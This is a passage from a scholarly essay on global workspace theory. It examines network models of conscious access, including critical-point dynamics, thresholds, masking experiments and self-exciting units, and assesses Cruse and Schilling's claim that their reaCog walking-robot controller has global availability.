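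A critical point is a value of σ at which activity can only just sustain itself. In *The signatures of conscious access and phenomenology*, Tagliazucchi (2017) proposes that the brain operates at such a point and that conscious access is the spread of self-sustaining activity through the whole network. His model has 998 patches of human cortex, linked according to brain scans of five men. A resting patch becomes active when the total strength of its connections from active patches exceeds a threshold. It then becomes refractory (temporarily unable to respond) and has a one-in-ten chance of recovering at each step.

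Activity starting in visual or auditory cortex switched between dying out and sustaining itself around a threshold of 0.045. (The paper is inconsistent about the direction. By its rule, a higher threshold should make spreading harder, but it reports that activity fades quickly when the threshold is low.) Near this value, distant patches also shared the most information, and an approximate measure of integrated information was close to its peak. Tagliazucchi hopes to reconcile workspace theory with integrated information theory in this way, treating the first as a theory of access and the second as a theory of experience.

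The model also produces competition without inhibitory connections. A patch that is active or refractory because of one stimulus cannot respond to another. Tagliazucchi started activity in the left and right visual cortex at the same time, with a separate threshold for each, and never found both sustaining themselves. He compares this to binocular rivalry. This exclusivity comes from patches already being occupied, whereas the first access condition describes inhibition between coalitions.

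His simulation of masking is less convincing. He activated the same patch twice and found that the second activation rarely spread if it came soon after the first. He says this matches Del Cul and colleagues' results. But in their experiment the digit came first, and the later mask prevented people from seeing it. In his simulation the earlier stimulus blocks the later one, which is closer to the attentional blink.

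A more basic difficulty is that Tagliazucchi's threshold combines the strength of the stimulus with the properties of the network that carries it. The claim about ignition concerns what happens when the stimulus becomes slightly stronger and the network stays the same. Dehaene and Changeux could test this because they varied the stimulus and the arousal current separately. Tagliazucchi's results show that a change in how easily activity spreads can determine whether it lasts, but not whether a small change in the stimulus can do the same.

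Sergent and colleagues' two groups of trials fit both accounts, but the failed trials might distinguish them. Close to a critical point, activity that eventually dies out should vary enormously in how far it spreads and how long it lasts. In a bistable network, most failures should fade at a similar rate, with long delays only when activity comes very near the boundary. Averaging over many trials would hide this difference.

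Winner-take-all dynamics may be compatible with operation near a critical point. *Recovery from disorders of consciousness* (Achilli, Cautru and colleagues, 2026) simulated a workspace of spiking neurons that has both, with each spike leading to about 0.988 others. The network sees a digit from 0 to 3, retains it during a delay, and then indicates whether it was even. Disabling 86 per cent of the inhibitory neurons, scattered across the network, reduced its score to 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. Strengthening the remaining inhibition by 70 per cent raised the score to 0.73. The network scored best when activity spread among the surviving inhibitory neurons at an intermediate level, slightly above the level before the damage.

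In this network, the balance of excitation and inhibition affects both the competition and the distance from the critical point. The scores don't show whether the network ignites, because it could remember a digit equally well whether its activity jumped to a new state or grew smoothly.

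## Thresholds for acting and thresholds for access

The fourth access condition requires a threshold. A modeller can give any network a readout threshold by choosing the activity level that counts as a response or as access. Bogacz and colleagues' accumulator responds when a unit reaches 0.4, and Klatzmann and colleagues count a stimulus as detected if prefrontal activity stays above 15 spikes per second. The self-exciting unit has a dynamical threshold, which comes from the network's own equations. When the unit's input exceeds 0.181, its low state no longer exists and its activity must rise.

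Suppose a lone accumulator unit with k = 1 receives inputs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in turn and settles at those levels. With a readout threshold of 0.4, two of the three stimuli count as accessed. With a threshold of 0.6, only one does, though nothing in the network has changed. By contrast, the self-exciting unit has no stable state between 0.113 and 0.887 at any input, so once it has settled, any threshold in that range gives the same classification. Activity in Klatzmann and colleagues' model also settles at one of two levels, so the exact value of its readout threshold, 15 spikes per second, matters fairly little.

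Global workspace theory needs a dynamical threshold, meaning one that affects how the brain processes a stimulus. In Gaillard and colleagues' list of conditions for access, a representation that is too weak or too brief doesn't enter the next stage of processing. If the threshold were only a cutoff chosen by a modeller, the modeller could move a stimulus into or out of consciousness without changing anything in the brain.

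A readout threshold can become part of the dynamics if another circuit detects when activity reaches it and responds. For example, neurons that start an eye movement when evidence reaches a certain level would make that threshold part of the larger network's dynamics. So for any threshold in a model, one should ask what the network does differently once activity crosses it.

### How strength and duration trade off

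Gaillard and colleagues' threshold applies to both duration and intensity, and the self-exciting unit has a threshold for both. After a stimulus ends, the unit stays on only if its activity has passed 0.5, the unstable state that separates low from high. The shortest effective stimulus is therefore one that lifts activity from 0.007 to 0.5 before it stops. Rearranging the unit's equation gives this duration as

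T = τ ∫ dx / (S(x + I) − x), from x = 0.007 to x = 0.5.

The table gives the result in time constants for several inputs. For comparison, it includes an ordinary leaky unit with k = 1 that starts at zero and has a readout threshold of 0.18.

| Input | Self-exciting unit: shortest duration | Input × duration | Leaky unit: shortest duration | Input × duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | never | – | never | – |
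| 0.2 | 8.4 | 1.68 | 2.30 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

An input of 0.15 never switches the self-exciting unit on, because the low state still exists at that strength. At 0.2, just above the limit, activity moves slowly past the level where the low state used to be, and this takes most of the 8.4 time constants.

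Bloch's law, which A. M. Bloch published in 1885, describes a simpler trade-off. The effect of a stimulus depends on its intensity multiplied by its duration, so a flash that is twice as bright needs to last only half as long to have the same effect. Cruse and Schilling, in *Mental States as Emergent Properties* (2015), infer that people experience a stimulus only if its intensity, added up over time, passes a threshold. This goes beyond the law as they state it, which is about how strong a stimulus seems, because a stimulus could seem gradually stronger as the product grew, without any threshold.

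If the law held exactly, the products in the table would all be the same. The self-exciting unit comes close only for inputs between 0.4 and 0.6. With weaker inputs, the product rises because of the dynamical threshold. It also rises with very strong inputs, because S levels off just below 1. This limits how fast activity can grow, so no stimulus shorter than about 0.69 time constants can switch the unit on, however strong it is. A filter in front of the unit could remove this limit by stretching a short, intense flash into a longer signal.

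The leaky unit follows the law better when inputs are strong and brief, but it too has a minimum input strength, since an input of 0.15 can never lift it to 0.18. A dynamical threshold would therefore be hard to distinguish from a readout threshold by measuring only how long stimuli of different strengths must last. The difference appears after the stimulus ends. If an input of 0.3 lasts 1.7 time constants, the self-exciting unit reaches 0.44 and falls back to 0.007. If it lasts 1.9, the unit passes 0.5 and ends at 0.993. The leaky unit peaks at 0.25 and 0.26 in these two cases, then decays to zero.

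Input from elsewhere in the brain can lower the dynamical threshold. A constant background input of 0.1 is too weak to switch the self-exciting unit on, but it lowers the unstable state from 0.5 to about 0.33. If the background input continues after the stimulus, an added input of 0.3 needs to last only 0.7 time constants, instead of 1.8, to switch the unit on. Gaillard and colleagues propose that top-down attention could help to build an assembly that ignites, and this is one way it could do so.

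### Responding to a shape without reporting it

People can respond to a stimulus they don't report seeing, which suggests that acting and access have different thresholds. Cruse and Schilling illustrate this with an experiment by Ulrich Ansorge and colleagues. As they describe it, participants first learned to press a button when a circle appeared on a screen, but not when a square appeared. In the critical trials, the circle appeared for about 30 milliseconds, then a square appeared for longer. Participants reported seeing only the square, yet they pressed the button.

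Cruse and Schilling (2015) describe an older version of the experiment in which one square was the signal to press the button and two squares flanking its position were the signal not to. In this version too, people pressed the button but reported only the two squares. Masking by later shapes that flank the first one without covering it is called metacontrast.

Ansorge, Klotz and Neumann, in *Manual and verbal responses to completely masked (unreportable) stimuli*, make the more cautious claim that a masked shape can affect how quickly people respond even when their score for detecting it is zero, which means they are guessing. A change in speed is a smaller effect than a button press that the visible stimulus forbids. They also point out that in most earlier experiments, people responded by hand in the speed task but spoke their answers in the detection task. The different results might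 therefore have come from the type of response instead of from awareness, and they ran two experiments to separate these possibilities.

Scalp recordings show more directly that an unseen shape can affect the motor system. Klotz, Heumann and colleagues (2008), in *Electrophysiological activation by masked primes*, measured the lateralized readiness potential, a difference in electrical activity between the two sides of the head that indicates which hand a person is preparing to move. Shapes made invisible by masking markedly affected both this potential and reaction times.

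These responses don't show the rational control of action that Block's definition of access requires, because someone who presses the button while seeing only a square is breaking the instruction as they understand it. The circle has affected what they do, but they can't use it as a reason. So a threshold for acting is not necessarily a threshold for access, even though control of action is part of the definition of access.

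### Cruse and Schilling's two thresholds

Cruse and Schilling explain the experiment with two thresholds on the same signal, a lower one for the motor response and a higher one for subjective experience. The experiment measures what people report, so strictly it is evidence about access. Their hypothetical network has a pathway for each combination of stimulus and response. In the circle experiment, pathway A would link the circle to pressing and pathway B the square to not pressing.

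1. The stimulus enters a low-pass filter, a unit whose output rises gradually towards a fixed level while the stimulus lasts and declines gradually afterwards.
2. The filter feeds an integrator, which adds up its input over time.
3. Each stimulus suppresses the other pathway for a limited time, and the two integrators also inhibit each other. The circle can't suppress pathway B in advance, because nothing is active there yet. When the square arrives, it can suppress pathway A.
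4. If an integrator reaches the lower threshold, it activates a "motivation unit" that starts the response. The motivation units inhibit each other, so only one response can run at a time, and a completed response switches its own unit off.
5. If an integrator reaches the higher threshold, the stimulus can be experienced.

In the masking experiment, integrator A passes the lower threshold before the square stops it, so the person presses the button. Integrator A never reaches the higher threshold, but integrator B has enough time to reach both, so the person experiences the square.

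This explanation depends on the integrators. In 2013, Cruse and Schilling compared each pathway's activity only to that of a low-pass filter, and suggested that a pathway inhibits its rivals only after passing the higher threshold. A simple filter's output starts to fall as soon as its stimulus ends, so the circle's signal would be strongest at 30 milliseconds, just as the square appeared. It would have passed the higher threshold by then or not at all, and the square could make no difference. But masks do make a difference. Gaillard and colleagues' participants could judge words shown for 29 milliseconds when no mask followed. An integrator's output keeps rising after the stimulus ends, as long as the filter still has some output, so the mask can interrupt this rise.

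A simplified version shows how tightly the experiment constrains the thresholds. Suppose the filter has a time constant of 30 milliseconds, the integrator has no leak, and the second stimulus stops the first integrator completely when it arrives. If the square immediately follows a 30-millisecond circle, integrator A stops at 37 per cent of the level it would reach with the circle alone. Any lower threshold below 37 per cent of that level and any higher threshold between 37 and 100 per cent will reproduce the result.

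Other data could narrow this range. Del Cul and colleagues showed digits for 16 milliseconds. With a higher threshold at 69 per cent of the final level, a digit would be visible if the mask came at least 44 milliseconds after the digit's onset, which is close to the average they measured. But choosing 69 per cent for this reason would be fitting the threshold to the data. The threshold would be tested only if the same value also predicted another result, such as how much earlier the mask could come if the digit were brighter.

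Cruse and Schilling write that the model "suffices to explain the basic properties" of the masking experiment. The model explains how a response can occur without a report, given two thresholds in the right order, but not why there is a second threshold or why it is higher. In the 2015 network, crossing the lower threshold activates a motivation unit. The higher one is a readout threshold set to fit the data, and crossing it changes nothing in the network.

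Cruse and Schilling come close to conceding this. Their conditions for experience include a suitable strength and duration of activity, and neuronal structures that they call unknown. They suggest that a pathway above the higher threshold might gain access to more of the brain's resources or store new information faster, but the network doesn't include these effects. In *Action Selection within Short Time Windows* (2014), they say they aimed to show masking and the delay between two tasks only "on a qualitative level". They wanted a structure that could help a walking robot handle several tasks at once, and leaving the higher threshold unexplained would be reasonable for that purpose.

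The 2013 account has an advantage here, despite its difficulty with the mask. In this account, a pathway inhibits its rivals only above the higher threshold, so that threshold has an effect within the network.

In a self-exciting unit, the higher threshold, above which activity lasts, can follow from the unit's equation instead of being chosen by the modeller. Suppose a motor circuit responds whenever the unit's activity reaches 0.3. An input of 0.3 that lasts 1.5 time constants raises the activity to about 0.34, which triggers the response, and the activity then falls back to rest. The person would act, but the unit would not ignite. A mask could produce the same outcome by inhibiting the unit before its activity passed 0.5. The modeller still chooses the motor threshold, which is a readout. Unlike the two lines in Cruse and Schilling's network, this example implies that activity should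 soon die away on trials without access and persist on trials with it.

Both explanations assume that acting and access depend on different amounts of the same signal. They could instead depend on separate routes, a fast one to the muscles and a slower one to the workspace. Simple reaction times to a flash are much the same whether or not a mask hides it, which fits either view. A single signal would reach the motor threshold before the mask arrived, while the mask might never affect a separate motor route. The views differ over stimuli that people do see. If there is one signal and the motor threshold is lower, any stimulus strong enough to reach access is also strong enough to affect a prepared response. If the routes are separate, damage or interference could block the response and leave access intact.

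### Access as a decision about the evidence

Theories that treat perception as inference give a reason for access to have a threshold. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* (Rorot, 2021) reviews several, including one that extends the neuronal workspace. In that theory, the brain forms hypotheses about what is causing its sensory input and collects evidence for them. Ignition occurs when a hypothesis has enough support for the brain to stop revising it and start choosing actions based on it. Choosing an action requires the hypothesis to stay fixed for a while, since a plan for catching a ball is of little use if the brain's estimate of the ball's position keeps changing. This would explain both why access has a threshold and why the winning content lasts.

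Rorot reports that simulations based on this idea reproduced both behaviour and brain recordings from experiments on masking and inattentional blindness. In these simulations, signal strength and attention to the signal were separate factors, as they are in workspace theorists' classification of unconscious stimuli.

In a network, the accumulated evidence is a unit's activity, and the required amount is a bound. In the leaky competing accumulator, the bound is a readout threshold. In the self-exciting unit, the bound is the unstable state once the stimulus ends, and the background input described above would correspond to an expectation that reduces the evidence required.

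Treating the accumulator's bound as the threshold for access would mistakenly equate access with a decision. In the task with drifting dots, a person can see and describe the dots while still undecided about their direction. The accumulator reaches its bound when the person decides, and by then the person has had access to the dots for a while. So fitting a model to choices and reaction times in this task doesn't locate the threshold for access to the dots, however good the fit.

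Decision and access can also occur without each other. In the masking experiments, the circle influences people's responses although they have no access to it, and Sergent and colleagues' participants sometimes reported sounds that required no decision from them.

Someone who holds the evidence view could reply that access is a decision about what is there, separate from any decision about what to do. The person watching the dots has settled that there are dots but not which way they are going. The response to the hidden circle may not count against the view either, because participants had learned the response beforehand and the circle only had to trigger it, whereas choosing a new response might require access. Releasing a prepared response could take less evidence than settling on a hypothesis for general use. This is a reasonable answer, but it brings back two thresholds, and only the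 higher one is a threshold for access.

Stephen Fleming's rival model, which Rorot describes, ties the threshold to report. It simulates how people decide between "I am aware of X" and "I am unaware of X". Being aware of an apple is very different from being aware of a hammer, but being unaware of either is much the same. People must therefore revise their beliefs more to conclude that they have seen something than to conclude that they have seen nothing, and Fleming identifies this larger revision with ignition. His model is explicitly about a decision, so the objection applies to it more directly if one takes it as an account of access.

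Rorot proposes distinguishing the two models with an experiment in which the presence and absence of an object would require equally large revisions and both would call for an action. Fleming's model would then predict no ignition, while the workspace version would still predict it. But since every trial would require an action, the experiment couldn't show whether ignition reflects access or the decision to act. That would require further trials in which participants had no task, as in Sergent and colleagues' study.

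Some researchers think perception and action are more closely connected than the objection assumes. *Sensorimotor supremacy* (Ansorge, Neumann and colleagues, 2008), which Cruse co-wrote, discusses the hypothesis that conscious perception draws on motor action. It also reviews evidence that hidden stimuli can shift attention and affect the processing of meaning. If the hypothesis is right, access may depend on what the motor system does with a stimulus. But the hidden circle reaches the motor system without being reported, so motor activity can't be sufficient for access.

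### Two units that meet all four conditions

A network can have a dynamical threshold and competition at the same time. Take two self-exciting units and let each inhibit the other with strength c:

τ dx₁/dt = −x₁ + S(x₁ + I₁ − c x₂)

τ dx₂/dt = −x₂ + S(x₂ + I₂ − c x₁)

If c = 0.5 and both units receive an input of 0.5 from rest, both rise to 0.993 and stay there while the inputs last. Each unit's inhibition cancels the other's input almost exactly, and self-excitation keeps both on, so this network doesn't satisfy the first access condition. It doesn't satisfy the second either, because when the inputs stop together, each unit receives a net inhibition of about 0.5. The high state disappears at a net inhibition of 0.18, so both switch off. Two active units could stay on together without input only if c were below about 0.2.

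With c = 1.5, one unit wins. If the inputs are 0.5 and 0.45, unit 1 passes 0.5 after about one time constant and approaches 1, while unit 2 peaks at about 0.07 and then declines. With equal inputs, both units would stay at about 0.24, but this balance is unstable, and even slight noise would decide the winner.

This second network has a single active coalition if each unit represents a group whose members excite one another. Inhibition from the winner keeps the loser close to zero. But a unit's activity can't exceed 1, so the inhibition it exerts can't exceed 1.5, and both units stay active if both inputs are above about 1.3. The network therefore meets the condition only for inputs below that level, or if something earlier in the pathway limits them.

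Unit 1 stays active after both inputs stop, settling at 0.993, while unit 2 stays off. As with a single unit, only fatigue or a reset would end this activity.

The network also ignites. If only unit 1 receives input and that input rises slowly, the unit's activity jumps from low to high, just as a single self-exciting unit's does. In the accumulator, a unit jumps this way only if it has an active rival to displace.

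The threshold comes from the equations. When unit 2 is at rest and receives no input, unit 1 needs almost the same strength and duration of input as it would alone. When both units receive equal inputs, each needs about 0.21 instead of 0.18, because even weakly active units inhibit each other. A stimulus can therefore fail to ignite the network because of a competitor that also fails to ignite it.

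A network of two equations can thus meet all four access conditions, which makes it a natural test case for the small network argument, although it still lacks broadcast.

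## Broadcast and global availability in a simple robot controller

The two-unit network described above can pick a winner, ignite it and keep it active, but it does not make the winning content available to other processes. The winner's only outgoing connections go to itself and to the rival it suppresses. If unit 1 represents a face and unit 2 a house, no part of the network can name the face, turn towards it or remember it.

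Availability requires receivers, and they have to get the content itself. Unit 1's activity tells a receiver that the face won but not, for example, where the face is. One way to deliver such details is a gate, which multiplies one signal by the strength of another. Take two objects, one 10 degrees to the left of centre (−10) and one 20 degrees to the right (+20), each with its own unit in the competition. The network multiplies each position by the activity of that object's unit, adds the results and sends the sum to every receiver:

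message = −10 x₁ + 20 x₂

If unit 1 ends at 1 and unit 2 at 0, every receiver gets the correct position, −10. But the accumulator with weak inhibition left its units at 0.73 and 0.53, which would produce a message of 3.3, a position where there is no object. Ignition also helps keep the message accurate when the stimulus is faint. If a faint stimulus leaves an accumulator's winner at 0.5, the message is −5, half the true distance. A self-exciting unit settles at 0.993 after any stimulus that switches it on, faint or strong, so it would send −9.9.

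A single winner and an all-or-none level of activity therefore make a broadcast more accurate, which may be one reason for a workspace to have them. But they don't provide a broadcast's receivers or the connections to those receivers.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini report in *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) that Baars requires positive feedback from the processes that receive a content, in addition to the workspace broadcasting it.

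In a network, this feedback could supply part of the excitation that keeps a winner active. Suppose a unit excites itself with a strength of only 0.6, instead of the 1 used earlier, and each of four receivers adds 0.1 if it responds to the content. With n receivers responding, the unit's activity obeys

τ dx/dt = −x + S((0.6 + 0.1n)x + I)

While a stimulus of 0.5 lasts, activity becomes high for any n. The table shows where it settles after the stimulus ends.

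| Receivers responding | Activity after the stimulus |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.993 |

The high state exists only if total excitation is at least 0.79, so a content fades if only one receiver responds to it. The second access condition would then depend on broadcast, because a content could stay active only if other processes used it. In Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux's 1998 proposal, by contrast, a representation can remain in the workspace until something evaluates it negatively.

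### A walking robot with local contests

Cruse and Schilling's robot controller, reaCog, is a good case for examining broadcast because its competition is simple enough to follow connection by connection and they claim that it has global availability. They built it to control walking, not to be conscious, then extended it so that it could plan, and only afterwards asked which psychological terms fitted it.

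The robot has six legs, and its design draws on experiments with stick insects. The version that Cruse and Schilling described in 2013 can move in 22 independent ways, three for each leg and four along the body. Six numbers fix the position and orientation of a body in space, so the controller must set 16 more values at every moment.

Each leg has its own controller with two main procedures, which are small neural networks. One swings the leg forward, and the other pushes it backward against the ground. Touching the ground ends the swing, and reaching a point far enough to the rear starts the next one. A few connections between neighbouring legs coordinate them. For example, a swinging hind leg delays the swing of the leg in front of it. At high speed the robot walks in the insects' "tripod" pattern, in which three legs swing while the other three support the body, even though no part of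 the network stores a gait.

Every procedure has a "motivation unit" whose activity, between 0 and 1, multiplies the procedure's output. The motivation units are gates of the kind described above. In each leg, the units for swinging and pushing excite themselves and inhibit each other, so only one wins. Other motivation units form coalitions. A "walk" unit and six leg units excite one another, and either a "forward" or a "backward" unit joins them. The coalitions for walking forward and backward therefore share most of their members.

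The active coalition also affects how the robot responds to its senses. Stimulating a certain sense organ makes a leg lift if the leg is swinging but not if it is on the ground. A related network, Navinet, steers an agent as a desert ant might navigate, and responds to a landmark only if the landmark belongs to the food source the agent is looking for. These effects resemble top-down attention, and Cruse and Schilling describe them that way.

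Up to this point, reaCog has many winners at once, one in each leg and others at higher levels. In workspace theory's terms, these contests belong to the specialised processors, which can work in parallel without consciousness.

The robot also has a model of its own body, a recurrent network that can take up any posture the real body can. During ordinary walking, the controller pulls the model's head in the direction of travel, the model's standing legs follow, and the controller copies the resulting joint movements to the real legs. The same network can fill in missing sensor readings, correct faulty ones, and predict how the body would move if it carried out a given command.

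### From a blocked leg to a new step

Planning begins when the usual procedures fail. *ReaCog, a Minimal Cognitive Controller Based on Recruitment of Reactive Systems* (Schilling and Cruse, 2017) gives the example of a robot whose left hind leg has moved far to the rear and is about to swing forward. The left middle leg and the right hind leg happen to be far forward. If the left hind leg lifts, nothing will support the rear of the body, and the robot will fall backwards.

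A backward step by the left middle leg would solve the problem, because that leg could then support the body while the hind leg swings. But the controller normally allows backward steps only when the robot is walking backwards. The controller therefore has to use a procedure outside its usual context to find this solution.

1. A problem detector responds as soon as the motivation unit for the hind leg's swing becomes active, before the leg leaves the ground.
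2. The detector flips a switch that sends motor commands to the body model instead of the body. The real robot stands still.
3. The detector also activates a layer of units arranged roughly like the legs. Activity spreads from the units for the left hind leg to their neighbours, with some random noise, so the search tends to start near the trouble.
4. Each of these units excites a partner in a winner-take-all layer. Motivation units that are already active inhibit their own partners there, which rules out whatever the robot is currently doing. One unit wins.
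5. The winner activates the corresponding motivation unit and so starts its procedure, for example a backward swing of the left middle leg.
6. The body model carries out the movement, and a second detector checks whether the simulated body would fall. If it would, a memory layer excludes that procedure and the search continues. If it would not, the real robot takes the step and then goes on walking.

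The three added layers have the same number of units, with one-to-one connections between them. The controller plans by running its ordinary walking procedures on the body model, and no separate planning module contains knowledge about walking.

Cruse and Schilling made their case for access consciousness before they had tested this search. In 2013, they had simulated the walking controller on a six-legged robot and Navinet on a wheeled one, but had not yet run tests on their physical robot, Hector. They called the winner-take-all layer and a proposed layer for words "still quite speculative". By 2015, they reported having tested the walking and navigation networks separately in software and hardware, but not every combination of parts in the complete system. The robot also had no procedure for storing a new solution. In 2017, Schilling and Cruse ran the planning system on a simulated robot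 and intended to transfer it to a physical one next.

### The case for access consciousness

Cruse and Schilling take their criteria from a review by Axel Cleeremans, who describes access-conscious representations as ones that a system can use to plan and guide action, to reason and to report verbally. They argue that reaCog meets the criteria for action because it tests a step internally and uses the result to choose what the body does. They add that it has global availability, which they regard as another mark of access consciousness.

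Cruse and Schilling base their argument for global availability on the difference between ordinary walking and planning. During ordinary walking, each procedure runs only in its own context, which they compare with unconscious processing. When a problem arises, the winner-take-all layer can activate almost any procedure, whatever its usual context. In their 2015 article, they conclude that every procedure this layer could activate is "globally available" and a possible element of access consciousness.

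Cruse and Schilling support the comparison with findings about skill. People have to concentrate on a new movement at first but can later perform it automatically. In reaCog, likewise, the problem detector would stay active until the new solution worked, after which the robot would no longer need its planning layers. They also cite experiments by Sian Beilock and colleagues in which trained athletes performed better when distracted than when concentrating on what they were doing. They suggest that activating the planning layer during a well-learned movement might restart learning and make the movement worse. These are predictions about a fuller system, since reaCog cannot yet store new solutions and so cannot show how they become automatic.

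Cruse and Schilling also consider the objection that their criteria would admit a chess program, which searches for a move by simulating the game internally. They reply that a chess program always works in the same context, whereas reaCog can use a procedure from another context. This distinguishes reaCog from a standard chess program, but not from one that consults a separate database of endgames whenever its normal search fails. Such a program would also go beyond its usual methods to solve a problem, yet few people would take this as a step towards consciousness.

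They do not claim that reaCog is conscious. They set experience aside because they believe it always accompanies certain network functions, although nobody yet knows which. On this view, no system could have exactly the same functions as a conscious person but lack experience. The list of functions is therefore very important, and they accept that theirs may be incomplete.

### Comparison with the neuronal workspace

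The neuronal workspace simulations contain about a hundred times as many neurons as reaCog. They also model the neurons' membranes, ion channels and receptors in detail, whereas reaCog's units add up their weighted inputs and limit the result to between 0 and 1. But the workspace simulations produce only simple outputs, such as responding or not responding, while Cruse and Schilling mainly wanted to control a complicated body on uneven ground.

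The simple units are not in themselves an obstacle to ignition. Consider a unit that obeys

τ dx/dt = −x + f(1.5x − 0.2 + I)

where f replaces negative values by 0 and values above 1 by 1. Without input, the unit can rest at 0 or at 1, and the boundary between these states is 0.4. If a lasting input exceeds 0.2, the low state disappears and activity jumps to 1, where it stays after the input ends. Whether reaCog's motivation units behave like this depends on their weights, but a model doesn't need spiking neurons or receptors to meet the four access conditions.

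Cruse and Schilling see further similarities between the two systems. Both have a winner-take-all stage that handles one item at a time and takes longer than automatic processing. They suggest that strong inhibitory signals in the competition could explain the brain waves that accompany conscious perception. Dehaene and Changeux's simulation gives this suggestion little support, because ignition in the simulation depended on feedback from higher levels rather than on inhibition between rivals.

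In the neuronal workspace, the winning assembly carries the conscious content, but reaCog's winner-take-all layer only points to a procedure. If anything in reaCog became conscious, it would be the activity of that procedure. Cruse and Schilling therefore say that reaCog needs no "re-representation", meaning a second copy of the content in a special place. The procedures, the planning layers and the body model together make up its workspace, and no single part of the system has access consciousness.

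Broadcast does not require a central copy, since a content could reach many users from wherever it first arises, as long as connections lead from there to them. But without a central copy, reaCog depends more on these connections, because it has no other means of sharing a content.

### What Cruse and Schilling say is missing

In 2013, Cruse and Schilling listed several gaps in the system. It cannot reason with symbols. It has to stop walking to plan, and it cannot look for a solution while doing something else, as people seem to do when an answer comes to them after they have turned to another task.

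Cruse and Schilling only sketched how reaCog could produce verbal reports. They proposed small networks for individual words, each connected to the motivation unit that gives the word its meaning. The robot could say "walk" if its "walk" unit were active, and hearing "walk" could activate the unit. Its sentences would be one word long. In one section of their 2015 article, Cruse and Schilling say that verbal report is not yet part of reaCog, but in the discussion they list the ability to communicate among its properties and name only linguistic reasoning as missing. The first statement is safer to rely on, because the word networks had only been proposed.

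Cruse and Schilling also said in 2013 that reaCog lacked metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking. The robot could use a model of its legs but could not represent itself as one object among others. In 2015 they took a more favourable view and sketched an extension with an "Ego" unit and a "Partner" unit, which would inhibit each other and share a single procedure for grasping. With a separate memory of where the partner last saw a sweet, the agent could predict that the partner would reach for the wrong hiding place after someone had moved the sweet. They had not yet added this extension to the complete network. It would let the agent represent another agent's mistaken belief, which planning a step does not require, but it would not provide general reasoning.

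### Being selectable and being broadcast

Cruse and Schilling count a procedure as globally available because the planning layer can activate it. Their claim is about the connections that lead to a procedure, whereas broadcast depends on connections that carry the selected content to other parts of the system. A controller could therefore make every procedure available in their sense without broadcasting anything.

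The ability to select any of many contents does not imply delivery to many processes, or vice versa. A controller might be able to select any of five procedures that each drive one muscle, but whichever procedure wins controls only that muscle. A building's single alarm can sound in five offices, even though it is the only signal that can be sent. Global workspace theory requires a workspace that many different contents can enter and that delivers each of them to many processes. Cruse and Schilling's argument supports only the first requirement, that many contents can enter.

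A defender could reply that the selected step does reach several parts of reaCog. It activates a motivation unit, which may excite others in its coalition. It also moves the body model, whose joint angles go back to the walking procedures, so other legs can respond to the imagined posture. The memory layer records that the robot has tried the step, and a detector checks the result. The selected step therefore has more than one user, and the detector's check even resembles the feedback that Baars requires, because a candidate proceeds only if the result is good.

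But most of this sharing doesn't depend on selection by the planning layer. The body model also supplies information to the walking procedures during ordinary walking, when nothing has won the planning competition. If this counted as global broadcast, every automatic step would be broadcast too, and the contrast between automatic and conscious control would disappear. The memory layer does respond specifically to the winner, but it only keeps the search from repeating itself.

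The proposed word networks have the same difficulty. In the 2015 sketch by Cruse and Schilling, any active motivation unit can excite its word, and a further competition chooses which word the robot says. The robot could therefore report an automatic movement as easily as one the planning layer had selected. To connect report with access, the design would need to favor the selected procedure in the competition among words, or let only that procedure take part.

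The signal from the problem detector is more like a broadcast than the winning step is. It stops the robot, redirects all the motor commands and starts the search, much like the fire alarm to which Baars and colleagues compare a broadcast. However, the signal never takes part in the winner-take-all competition. A person in the robot's position would presumably become aware that a leg was stuck and then think of ways to free it. In reaCog, the competition selects only among the possible remedies. The stuck leg triggers the competition, but the fact that it is stuck is not available to the rest of the system as a content.

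The competition also differs from the one in workspace theory, where a content wins because it has strong support from the senses, attention or other members of its coalition. In reaCog's planning layer, the procedures that are already active start at a disadvantage, and noise helps to choose among the others. This is a sensible way to find an untried movement but a poor model of how a face or a sound becomes conscious. Cruse and Schilling acknowledge that something other than this layer might have to direct attention in perception.

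A stronger test of global availability would involve processes that use the same content in different ways. Suppose the robot finds that it can free a hind leg by stepping backward with a middle leg. The navigation network could use this to avoid ground where its legs keep getting stuck, the word network could report the step, and a memory could store the posture in which it worked. The six steps of the planning example need none of these uses. The robot can therefore solve its problem without global broadcast, which weakens the case that the solution shows access.

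### Gutknecht's commentary and the reply

*The “Bottom-Up” Approach to Mental Life*, Gutknecht's commentary published with the 2015 article, is largely sympathetic. He thinks Cruse and Schilling show convincingly how an animal that could only react might have evolved into one that could plan. Its ancestors would only have needed to disconnect their motor commands from the body and send them to an existing model of it, without evolving a new planning organ.

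He also examines the claim that mental properties "emerge" in reaCog. In the strongest philosophical sense, an emergent property has causal powers of its own, and nobody could predict it even from complete knowledge of the parts. Cruse and Schilling mean only that they did not deliberately build the property in and would not have expected it at first sight. Gutknecht finds this weaker sense unproblematic. Emergence in this sense is weak evidence of consciousness, because whether a property surprises its designers depends on what they know.

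Gutknecht proposes three constraints on explanations of this kind: the mechanism should be biologically plausible, researchers should still be able to understand the system as it becomes more complex, and there should be adequate criteria for deciding when a robot's behaviour matches that of an animal or a person. He applies the last constraint to Cruse and Schilling's account of happiness, which suggested that making the problem detector less sensitive would lead reaCog to take more risks, as happy people do. Gutknecht asks whether the robot would take the same kind of risks as happy people.

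He does not ask the same question about global availability, although his constraint applies there too. A robot procedure may be called "available" because it can be used in an unusual context, and a human thought because it can inform speech, memory and planning. The robot provides evidence about access only if both are available in the same sense.

Cruse and Schilling (2015), in *The Bottom-Up Approach*, reply that they fully agree with Gutknecht. They admit that their example of happiness was sketchy and offer better-studied cases. Stressed crayfish avoid lit areas that they would normally explore, and drugs that reduce anxiety in mammals eliminate this avoidance. Fruit flies that cannot escape from a heated floor eventually become passive. Cruse and Schilling think reaCog could imitate the crayfish by changing the thresholds of its local competitions, and the flies by freezing the layer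 that starts its search.

On biological plausibility, they point out that real brains also contain neurons that do not spike. On complexity, they argue that researchers can at least analyse an artificial system mathematically, because they know all its details. Both replies are reasonable, but neither concerns broadcast.

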